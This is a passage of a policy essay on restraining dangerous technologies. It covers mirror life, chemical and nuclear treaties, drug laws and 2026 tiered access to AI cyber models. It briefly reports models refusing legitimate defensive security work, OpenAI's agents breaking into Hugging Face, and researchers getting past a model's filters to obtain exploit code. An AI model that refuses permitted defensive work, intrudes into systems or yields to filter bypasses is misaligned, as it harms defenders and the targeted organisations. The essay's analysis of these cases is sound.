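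Some of these scientists were giving up their own project. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a large American grant for mirror cells, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants in 2019, totalling nearly $4 million, for work meant "to design, construct, and safely deploy" such cells, and that the European Union and China had also expressed interest in the research. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass explain that they had begun working on a mirror cell around 2018, and describe themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who rarely call for a ban. Scientists who give up work they had hoped would succeed are more believable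 than people with nothing to lose.

*How tempting it is.* Single mirror molecules may make good medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror bacteria could in theory manufacture these molecules cheaply, but WHO thinks that improved chemical methods could supply enough of them without bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria don't exist, and by most accounts they would have few benefits. An actor who accepts that the benefits would be small and the disaster enormous has no reason to build them first, and little reason to copy a rival who does. In the race example, the risk stayed at 20% even when both laboratories skipped the tests, but a second mirror life project would add its own chance of disaster for almost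 no gain.

The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that, soon after the warning, the people who wrote it did not believe anybody was still actively trying to build mirror bacteria. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund then organised meetings at the Institut Pasteur and in Manchester. In May 2026, Mint reported that the moratorium had held so far. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports a further conference in Singapore on 28 September 2026.

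International bodies have mostly supported the warning. WHO published its guidance in February 2026. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for a global forum to define red lines and strengthen monitoring well before anyone can build a mirror organism. The US National Academies held a workshop on the science and possible governance of mirror life, and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

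The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* aims to turn the warning into policy. Its four co-chairs include a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, the president of the European Research Council (a major funder), and the president of a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They serve as individuals, so they don't commit their institutions.

These endorsements are less independent than they look. The National Academies held their workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which also provides the secretariat for Carnegie's group. That doesn't make the conclusions wrong, but the fund is involved in much of the discussion, so a mistake could pass from one body to the next.

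Governments have done less. In July 2026, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) was still urging American policymakers to start work on legislation and treaties, because both take so long. In October, MK's *Учёные приблизились к созданию очень опасных искусственных организмов* (2026) reported that The Economist had called for limits on international funding for research that leads directly to mirror organisms, and on the use of AI in such work. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recommends that companies also screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Nearly all of this is still advice, so the restraint rests mainly on scientists who have agreed not to create mirror life.

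Almost nobody wants to ban mirror molecules, so someone must decide how close research may come to creating a living mirror cell. WHO reports that some scientists would stop short of building a mirror ribosome, the mirror version of the structure that makes a cell's proteins. At a panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping frameworks that try to anticipate every danger. A narrow line is easier to agree on and restricts medical research less. But if it is very near the finished organism, anyone who crosses it will have little work left to create one.

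Some scientists are less worried about mirror bacteria. Dr Perrin, quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI 2025), thought that the *Science* article exaggerated the danger. Perrin wanted more discussion of how the immune system could respond, how complicated it is for a microbe to cause disease, and the many drugs available. British science advisers have also noted that the mirror structure that helps a bacterium evade immunity might make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells (KZ24).

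WHO's partial answer is that only a few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, and that even if people had good treatments, protecting every affected species and the environment would probably be impossible. Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so both sides are reasoning from ordinary biology. Making one could settle the matter, but that is what the warning is meant to prevent. Since there is so little to gain from mirror bacteria, even a modest chance that the warning is right seems like enough reason not to build them.

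Mint lists five conditions to explain why the restraint has held: the field agreed that the harm could not be contained, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous part, the community was small, no state had staked its position on developing the technology first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. It argues that all five were necessary. One case can't show that, but the list fits the earlier record fairly well. Blinding lasers were also easy to give up, while the Soviet biological programme had a powerful state behind it.

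A bigger problem is that the restraint has hardly been tested. WHO thinks that mirror life is at least a decade away and would require large investments, so nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in the less than two years since the warning, even without a moratorium. The restraint will be tested when a well-funded laboratory could build one in a year or two.

Kalra and colleagues expect that some scientists may try to create mirror life anyway. They might reject the warnings, believe they can control the risks, or think mirror life could work as a controllable weapon. The unilateralist's curse describes the first two groups. Kalra and colleagues also think there would be few reliable early signs, and that by the first successful experiment it might already be too late for any defence. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that rules for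 other dangerous technologies can allow for some violations because society can limit the damage, but that it might not be able to do so with mirror life.

Kalra and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite of what governments did with the atomic bomb. They want the United States to promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. They think secrecy is infeasible and destabilising because the materials and skills are available around the world, and they want early cooperation with China. Their advice makes sense for a technology that endangers whoever builds it. Defensive research could still cause trouble if other countries mistake it for preparation.

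Some defensive work has started. Researchers at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham have proposed a test that could identify mirror cells by attaching fluorescent molecules to different parts of a cell and measuring the light they emit. Techno-Science's *How can we detect "mirror life"?* explains that the method is theoretical and that its inventors propose to develop it on ordinary cells first. Such a test would help inspectors but wouldn't treat people who had been infected.

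### When AI lowers the cost of invention

Several of the protections against mirror life depend on research being expensive. Issues in Science and Technology notes that people who want to cause a catastrophe cannot currently do the necessary foundational research alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that continued progress could make the work cheaper and simpler, so a wider range of people might try. AI could make this happen much faster.

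AI advisers might improve everyone's judgement, but growth in the number of actors able to carry out a dangerous project could cancel out the benefit. If that number rose from 20 to 200 while each actor's chance of error fell from 5% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one went ahead by mistake would barely change, from 64% to 63%, assuming they acted independently. If most of them consulted the same AI system, their mistakes would be correlated, so it would be less likely that anyone made a mistake but more likely that many did at once. Better advice also wouldn't stop people who understand the danger and want to cause harm.

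There would also be less time. If research went ten times faster, a project now a decade away would take one year, or five and a half if half of that decade is laboratory work that AI can't speed up. Carnegie's group and the UN board would probably still be useful on the longer timetable, but a treaty that took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention would come too late on either.

Sandberg observes that research is more sensitive to bans than finished technologies, because researchers usually work openly, obey the law and want funding and prestige. The mirror life warning worked because such researchers heeded it. Grants and colleagues' disapproval would not influence AI systems doing research in the same way, so the restraint would have to come from whoever builds or runs them. That could be an advantage while only a few companies have systems good enough to help, because there would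 be fewer people to persuade, but the advantage would disappear once many people can run such systems privately.

A technology explosion might also require people to give up many technologies at once. Suppose there were twenty dangerous technologies, and the restraint on each had a 95% chance of lasting ten years. If the restraints failed independently, the chance that all twenty would last would be only 36%. For a 90% chance that all of them last, each would need to be about 99.5% reliable, and nothing in the historical record suggests that bans are that reliable.

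The restraints might well not fail independently, since a war between major powers could end several of them at once. Setting up a restraint can also take a good deal of effort. For mirror life, 38 prominent scientists had to write a long report and persuade their own field, even though hardly anyone needed the invention. Twenty such campaigns in the same few years would compete for the same experts and officials. Some of the twenty technologies would probably be as tempting as nuclear weapons were in 1942, and a country that gave up all of them could fall well behind one that gave up only the useless ones.

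## How can a rule allow one use and forbid another?

Most dual-use technologies are too useful to give up, so governments usually want a rule that stops the harmful uses and allows the rest. They already have such rules for poisonous chemicals, nuclear energy and recreational drugs, and in 2026 AI companies began writing them for models that can hack computers. These rules differ in where they separate allowed uses from forbidden ones, which affects how well they would work if many new inventions arrived quickly.

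### A rule about purpose

Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War. Chemical companies now make millions of tonnes of it a year, mainly for foams and hard plastics. A ban on phosgene would close a large part of the plastics industry, but leaving it unregulated would give any army a ready supply of a chemical weapon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this in its definitions. Under Article II, a chemical weapon is any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, unless somebody intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. "Toxic" covers any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The permitted purposes are:

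- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses
- protection against chemical weapons
- military uses that don't rely on a chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control

A rule can allow a chemical for some purposes and forbid it for others, which lawyers call the *general purpose criterion*. For example, phosgene is legal when it is used to make plastic but is a chemical weapon when it is loaded into an artillery shell.

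The words about types and quantities matter because nobody can inspect an owner's intentions. Plastics plants that need phosgene normally make it and use it up on the same site, because it is dangerous to store or move. A warehouse full of phosgene cylinders would therefore need an explanation, whatever the owner said about his plans.

The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine how closely inspectors watch each chemical. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no civilian use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which can be used to make mustard gas or ballpoint pen ink. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, including phosgene.

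A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year must report how much it makes and for what purpose, and its government passes the report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors may visit plants that make more than 200 tonnes. They give five days' notice, normally stay for no more than a day, and check that the plant matches its declaration and isn't making any Schedule 1 chemicals. They can't account for every kilogram. If a plant makes 100,000 tonnes a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 1,000 tonnes, five times the inspection threshold.

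The big advantage of a purpose-based rule is that it covers chemicals nobody has invented yet. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret, and the agents were not on any schedule when attackers used one against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018. Governments added them to Schedule 1 in 2020. But using a Novichok as a weapon had been illegal since the Convention took effect in 1997, because its definition of a chemical weapon does not depend on the schedules.

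AI makes this advantage larger. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who use AI to look for medicines, reported that they had reversed their software's goal so that it would design toxic molecules. In under six hours it generated 40,000, including known nerve agents and many molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. They didn't make any of them, and some of the predictions are probably wrong. Still, the general purpose criterion already covered all 40,000, which no committee could have reviewed for a schedule in a reasonable time.

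The inspections are much less flexible than the ban. Chlorine isn't on any of the Convention's schedules, because water companies use it everywhere, so countries don't have to declare their stocks. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared chemical arsenal. In 2016, investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that Syrian forces had since dropped chlorine on towns. The ban plainly covered this use, but routine declarations and inspections could not have warned of it.

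A permitted purpose can also be vague. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement, which the Convention permits but does not define. In 2021, the members decided, over Russian objections, that spraying such chemicals is not a legitimate form of law enforcement.

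Despite these failures, the members had destroyed every declared stockpile by July 2023. It helped that armies had a low opinion of chemical weapons and that making them in quantity leaves physical traces. A purpose-based rule for a lie detector would have neither advantage. Police could ask permitted and forbidden questions with the same device, and there would be no stockpile to find. Only a record of the questions could show which kind they had asked, and the police would probably keep that record themselves.

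### A rule about activities and users

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies much less on purpose. It divides countries by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that had may keep their weapons for now, but they promise to negotiate on disarmament. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for members to share equipment and knowledge.

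Article IV poses a difficulty because a peaceful programme can do most of the enrichment that a military one needs. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations mostly need 3 to 5%, and bombs usually use about 90%. Engineers measure enrichment effort in *separative work*, and most of it goes into the early stages, when there is the most unwanted material to remove. The table assumes that the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

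| Enrichment | Typical use | Share of the work towards 90% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Power stations | 66% |
| 20% | Research reactors | 90% |
| 60% | Very few civilian uses | 98% |

A country can therefore follow the rules and still come close to a weapon. Iran, a member, defended its enrichment as a right under Article IV and began enriching to 60% in 2021. Members may also leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, kept the equipment and skills it had built up as a member, and tested a bomb in 2006.

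The treaty has still probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a good deal. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade, but more than sixty years later nine do. Alliances also helped, since a country under American protection has less need for its own bomb. Making a bomb also requires large plants and scarce materials, which has helped limit the spread, but a technology explosion might remove that requirement.

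Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a rare example of a rule permitting a use that governments later gave up. In the 1960s, engineers in both superpowers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. The treaty promised that countries without nuclear weapons could share the benefits cheaply. A country with nuclear weapons would set off the explosions for them, under international observation, because a device that can dig a harbour can also be used as a weapon.

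No country ever received this service. The United States carried out 27 explosions in its own programme and stopped in 1973. One of them, the Sedan test of 1962, moved about 12 million tons of earth and spread fallout over several states. The Soviet Union carried out more than 120, including at least one to put out a burning gas well. In 1974, India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a device that it described as peaceful, but Raja Ramanna, who led the project, admitted in 1997 that it had been a bomb. The plutonium came from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

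Even countries that already had nuclear weapons could use a digging project as a weapon test. In 1976 the superpowers agreed to limit each peaceful nuclear explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit as for weapon tests, so that neither could test a larger bomb under the pretence of digging a canal. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose. It has not come into force, but members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed in 2000 to interpret Article V of their treaty in light of the 1996 treaty.

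Peaceful explosions were easy to give up, because the gas they released was radioactive and ordinary digging worked well enough. If they had been the only way to build something valuable, governments might have tolerated the ambiguity for much longer, roughly as they do with enrichment because power stations need the fuel.

Several proposals for AI borrow from this treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. It would restrict training because training needs large quantities of specialised chips, and because rules on use begin only after a dangerous model exists. Controls on enriched uranium similarly apply before anyone has built a bomb.

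*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. A common criticism of the analogy is that nuclear weapons are a narrow technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Some works also warn that control by a club of advanced countries would entrench inequality between states, as many countries already complain the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. One argues that the superpowers agreed to that treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other's weapons, which gave them a shared interest in stopping other countries from getting their own. After an intelligence explosion, the leading country might never be that vulnerable, and would then have less reason to accept limits.

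### Lists, classes and licences

New recreational drugs are a good model for a technology that keeps changing. A chemist can alter a banned drug slightly and sell the result as a legal one. The European Union's drugs agency counted 14 new substances in 2005, 41 in 2010 and 101 in 2014, or about two a week at the peak. By the end of 2024 it was monitoring more than 1,000.

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act of 1971 controls only the substances on a list, so a substance is legal until the government adds it. In April 2010, Britain banned mephedrone, a stimulant that shops had sold as plant food, along with a class of many related chemicals. Sellers soon offered naphyrone, which was just outside the definition, and the government had to ban that in July. In 2011, Parliament allowed ministers to ban a substance for a year while experts studied it. This shortened the delay before a ban, but someone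 still had to notice each drug and ban it.

If new products arrive at a steady rate, the number legally on sale while awaiting a decision is the arrival rate multiplied by the average delay before officials decide. With 101 new drugs a year and a delay of one year, that is about 100 drugs at any time. If new drugs appeared ten times faster and officials still took a year, it would be about 1,000.

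A ban on a whole class of drugs helps until somebody finds a different class. China controlled all fentanyl-like drugs as a class in May 2019, and very few new ones appeared in Europe afterwards. But another family of strong opioids, the nitazenes, began to appear that same year.

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 reversed the default. It prohibits making, importing or supplying any substance that can affect a person's mental state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, so Parliament had to exempt everything it wanted to keep legal, including alcohol, tobacco, caffeine, medicines, food and approved research. Simple possession remained legal outside prisons.

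The definition was so broad that sellers could no longer get around the law with a new molecule, and more than 300 shops soon stopped selling these drugs. Disputes then centred on borderline substances. The government's drug advisers concluded that "poppers", which widen the blood vessels, fell outside the definition because their effect on the brain is indirect. In 2017, some prosecutions over nitrous oxide collapsed because the gas is also an anaesthetic, and the Court of Appeal then ruled that canisters for party use were not exempt medicines.

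The effect on health is less clear. In England and Wales, deaths involving new psychoactive substances fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018. Sales had partly moved from shops to street dealers, who ignore the law however well Parliament words its definition.

New Zealand tried licensing psychoactive products. Its Psychoactive Substances Act of 2013 banned each product until its manufacturer proved that it posed no more than a low risk of harm. Some existing products could stay on sale in the meantime under interim approvals, but fewer than 50 of an estimated 200 or more received them. The number of shops selling these products fell from several thousand to about 150.

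Queues outside the remaining shops and reports of illness soon turned the public against the law. In May 2014, Parliament cancelled every interim approval. After protests about animal testing, it also barred the regulator from using animal tests as evidence that a product was safe, though the regulator could still use them as evidence of danger. More than a decade later, the regulator had not fully approved any product, so New Zealand's licensing system was in practice a ban. An illegal market continued, and coroners linked synthetic cannabis to at least 40 deaths in about a year from mid-2017.

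Two simple expressions help to compare the defaults. Suppose n new products arrive each year and a review takes T years. A share h of them is harmful, each doing damage D for every year on sale, and each of the others brings a benefit B. Then the cost of waiting for the reviews is

allowed until banned: n × T × h × D

banned until allowed: n × T × (1 − h) × B

If one product in twenty is harmful, banning first is better only when a harmful product does more than 19 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. Faster invention does not by itself change which default is better, since n and T appear in both expressions, but it increases the loss from choosing the wrong one.

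Britain's blanket ban was easy to pass because most lawmakers saw almost no benefit in recreational drugs. Most products of a technology explosion would probably be useful, so banning them by default would mean losing far more benefits. A default ban would make more sense in a field like pathogen design, where a single harmful product could do more harm than thousands of useful ones do good.

The comparison assumes that a review takes equally long under either default, which is often false. A manufacturer whose product is banned until allowed has a reason to pay for tests and hand over the results. If the product is allowed until banned, the manufacturer may prefer not to know about its risks, and officials have to find the evidence themselves. But a regulator that has to give permission can also delay forever with little consequence for itself, because nobody can identify the people whom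 an unapproved product would have helped.

New Zealand's law also required officials to consider only risk, which gave them no reason to approve anything. Medicine regulators approve drugs with serious side effects if the benefits outweigh them. Alcohol would surely have failed New Zealand's test if Parliament had not exempted it.

Numerical thresholds go out of date, much as lists do. For example, better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train an AI model with a given ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 calculations as a possible initial ceiling for training a model, and suggest that experts regularly revise it. They point out that the European Commission can already update its thresholds without a full vote of Parliament.

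### Tiered access to AI models in 2026

AI companies can offer different versions of the same technology to different people. They usually keep a model on their own servers, so a customer can use it without having a copy. The company can watch what the customer does, refuse some requests and close the account.

Anthropic used this approach in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. The company gave the model to a group of defenders through its Project Glasswing programme. It named eleven outside organisations as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

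In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They were based in more than 15 countries and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. The earlier partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so many that checking and repairing them had become the main difficulty.

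This helps large organisations first. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 need them, the roughly 200 that had access in June were one in a thousand. Many of the others use software that the partners repair, but a small hospital still has to install the repairs, and its own programs may get no attention.

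Admitting everyone would create a different problem. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance each year that a criminal steals its access or an employee misuses it. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one such case in a given year is 39%, and with 200 it is 87%. A company can close a stolen account, so this is less serious than a stolen copy of the model, but the company may not notice the misuse in time.

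On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to trusted partners, and Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block many questions about hacking and biology. A week earlier, Anthropic had said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such abilities. It may have finished those safeguards during that week, but no outside body had to confirm this before the release.

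The filters can't detect a user's purpose, because a programmer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may type the same request. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick which gets slightly past the filter still yields nothing dangerous. As a result, honest users have some of their requests refused.

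### The export controls on Fable 5

A rule about who may use a technology needs some way to tell permitted users from forbidden ones. The US government imposed its export controls on both models on 12 June, banning foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the ban covered even foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

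The government never published the order, but there is good evidence that it existed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that an American official confirmed the order. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes a later letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Bloomberg had seen.

The legal basis is less certain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used this power for chip shipments to China, but never so broadly.

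The government issued the order after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including its own older ones and a competitor's, could do the same. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, and the government has not published its side. If Anthropic is right, the order removed a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, while attackers could still get the same abilities elsewhere.

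On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners". On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), 18 days after they began. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also stopped more ordinary programming work. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models for testing.

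OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without a public order. Wingrove and Metz report that, at the administration's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Within about three weeks, far faster than any treaty, the government had gained a say over who could use new AI models. But outsiders could not read the rule or the reasons for it, and other companies could not tell what would trigger the next order. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law.

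### OpenAI's tiers

The same questions arose in September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public received a version that refuses much of this work, while a small group of testers got the advanced abilities first. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name those organisations.

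In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. An attacker who tried ten times, with an independent 8.5% chance each time, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to suspicious ones, so the actual danger is probably lower, but refusals alone would not stop an attacker who keeps trying.

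Refusals can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence, but they refused, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to complaints of this kind by giving defenders it had vetted a more permissive version of GPT-5.6.

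In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers who test the security of computer systems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, lists extra identity checks, more monitoring and more frequent check-ins when a user requests something risky. Some customers may also use the models on behalf of other organisations. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, only the approved partner then uses the model directly, and the conditions can include a defined scope for the tests and human supervision.

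Monitoring means the company sees its customers' most sensitive work. OpenAI told some users that it would use data from their security sessions to improve its models even if they had opted out of sharing. After an angry response, it said they could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse. A security firm has to trust OpenAI on this, even though OpenAI could become its competitor.

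Politics also affects who gets access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. These are reasonable choices for an American company, but a government outside the group has no right of access and nobody to appeal to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least set out its permitted uses in a text that every member had accepted.

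Tiered access to one company's model can give defenders time to repair their systems, but it can protect the public only until somebody releases an equally good model without restrictions. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release their models without safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has since found two OpenAI models far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding ways into a network. With their safeguards off, both broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The simulation had no security team defending it, so these results don't show that the models could defeat any real company's defenses.

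### How the methods compare

Combining the methods would cover some of their weaknesses. A general ban on harmful purposes could apply to every new invention immediately. Officials could also require licences in the few fields where a single mistake would be intolerable, and use tiered access while they decide what to allow. The table compares how well each method works on its own.

| Method | Fast invention | New variants | Secrecy | Dual use |
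|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (Chemical Weapons Convention) | The ban keeps up, but the inspection lists fall behind | Covers them automatically | Poor for common materials that nobody has to declare | Good if harmful uses leave physical signs |
| Activity and user (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | Poor, because changing the rules takes years | Covers new bomb designs, but new production methods may escape controls | Fairly good while production needs large plants | Poor when peaceful work does most of the military work |
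| List of banned items (UK, 1971) | Poor, because the backlog grows with each invention | Misses them until officials act | Poor, because officials must first find the product | Poor unless the list comes with exceptions |
| Blanket ban with exemptions (UK, 2016) | Good | Covers them, with disputes at the edges | Poor, because sales move underground | Blocks good uses that nobody thought to exempt |
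| Licence (New Zealand, 2013) | Safe, but useful products wait | Bans them until a review | Poor against illegal sellers | Good only if the regulator is willing to approve something |
| Tiered access (AI models, 2026) | Good, because a company can change access within days | Each new model needs testing first | Good on company servers, very poor once copies circulate | Mixed, because filters block some defenders and miss some attackers |

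## How should a decision be made when the harm is not yet known?

A regulator judging a new invention can mistakenly allow something that turns out to be disastrous, or forbid something that would have done a lot of good. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, describes a similar dilemma about timing. A government that acts early, with little information, may stifle useful work or lock in badly designed rules, while one that acts late may have lost its chance to do much.

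Wrongly banning a technology is often easier to correct than wrongly allowing it, because a government can lift a ban but can't recall a pathogen that has been released. Delay can also do permanent harm, though. If a medicine would save 100,000 lives a year, five years of extra testing would mean half a million deaths that it could have prevented. The right choice therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be, how likely it is, and what the regulator would learn by waiting.

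### When delay pays

Suppose a technology would bring $10 billion a year in benefits indefinitely, but there is a 1% chance that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous and people use it, it causes a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. A five-year test would reveal the truth. At a discount rate of 4% a year, the benefits are worth $250 billion today, so allowing the technology now is worth

0.99 × $250bn − 0.01 × $10,000bn = $147.5bn

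If the regulator waits for the test, the benefits start five years later, and only if the technology is safe. Waiting is worth

0.99 × $250bn / 1.04^5 = $203bn

Waiting is better by about $56 billion, even though the technology looks worthwhile today. The extra value comes from being able to say no after the test. More generally, delay pays when

p × D > (1 − p) × L

where p is the chance that the technology is dangerous, D is the cost of the catastrophe and L is the benefit lost during the test, here about $44.5 billion. The table shows how the answer changes with p.

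| Chance that it is dangerous | Allow it now | Wait five years for the test | Longest test worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $240bn | $205bn | 1 year |
| 0.5% | $199bn | $204bn | 6 years |
| 1% | $148bn | $203bn | 13 years |
| 2% | $45bn | $201bn | 43 years |
| 3% | −$58bn | $199bn | No limit |

The same reasoning applies to lives. If the medicine has a 1% chance of being dangerous, a five-year delay saves lives on average only if the disaster would kill more than about 50 million people.

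Waiting for a test can be worthwhile even if the test is imperfect. At a 1% chance of danger, waiting is worth $187 billion even if the test misses one dangerous technology in five. If the test provides no information, waiting is worth $121 billion, which is less than allowing the technology at once. A moratorium is therefore a loss if nobody uses it to study the danger or build a protection. And if a technology explosion made each invention obsolete within five years, a five-year test would amount to a ban.

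### Why use should start slowly

A regulator can allow a new technology in some sectors and not others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it has a constant chance of arriving each year, so every year without one makes people more confident that there won't be one. In the paper's example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

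A disaster damages every sector that uses the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's quality, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. Half of the sectors using it can't switch back. When the two technologies suit all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt the new one once

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

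N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses, which is the old technology's future output plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, from 1 in the safest sector to 5 in the most dangerous. ρ is the discount rate, 4%, and the two g's are growth rates.

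The safest sectors should switch first. With the old technology improving by 2% a year, solving the inequality with the paper's numbers gives these dates:

| Growth of the new technology | First sector switches | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

Adoption speeds up over time. In the slower-growing case, the first half of the economy takes 17 years to switch and the second half takes eight. Halving the chance of a disaster roughly doubles the damage worth risking, which lets only a few more sectors switch early on but many at once later.

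The faster-growing technology starts earlier but takes longer to spread. It spreads more slowly for two reasons. First, the harm in a sector that cannot stop using the technology grows along with it. At a 4% discount rate, a yearly loss that starts at $1 has a present value of $71 if it grows by 2.6% a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. Second, more of a faster-growing technology's value lies in the distant future, so a year's delay loses only about 0.2% of the total, compared with about 1.4% in the slower case. Both reasons depend on damage being large compared with output. Where it would be small, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies faster adoption.

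Private firms would adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. They would perhaps also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A single tax on all uses can delay adoption but can't correct the order. A *regulatory sandbox* can correct it by letting the safer sectors choose freely and keeping the technology out of the most dangerous ones until a set date.

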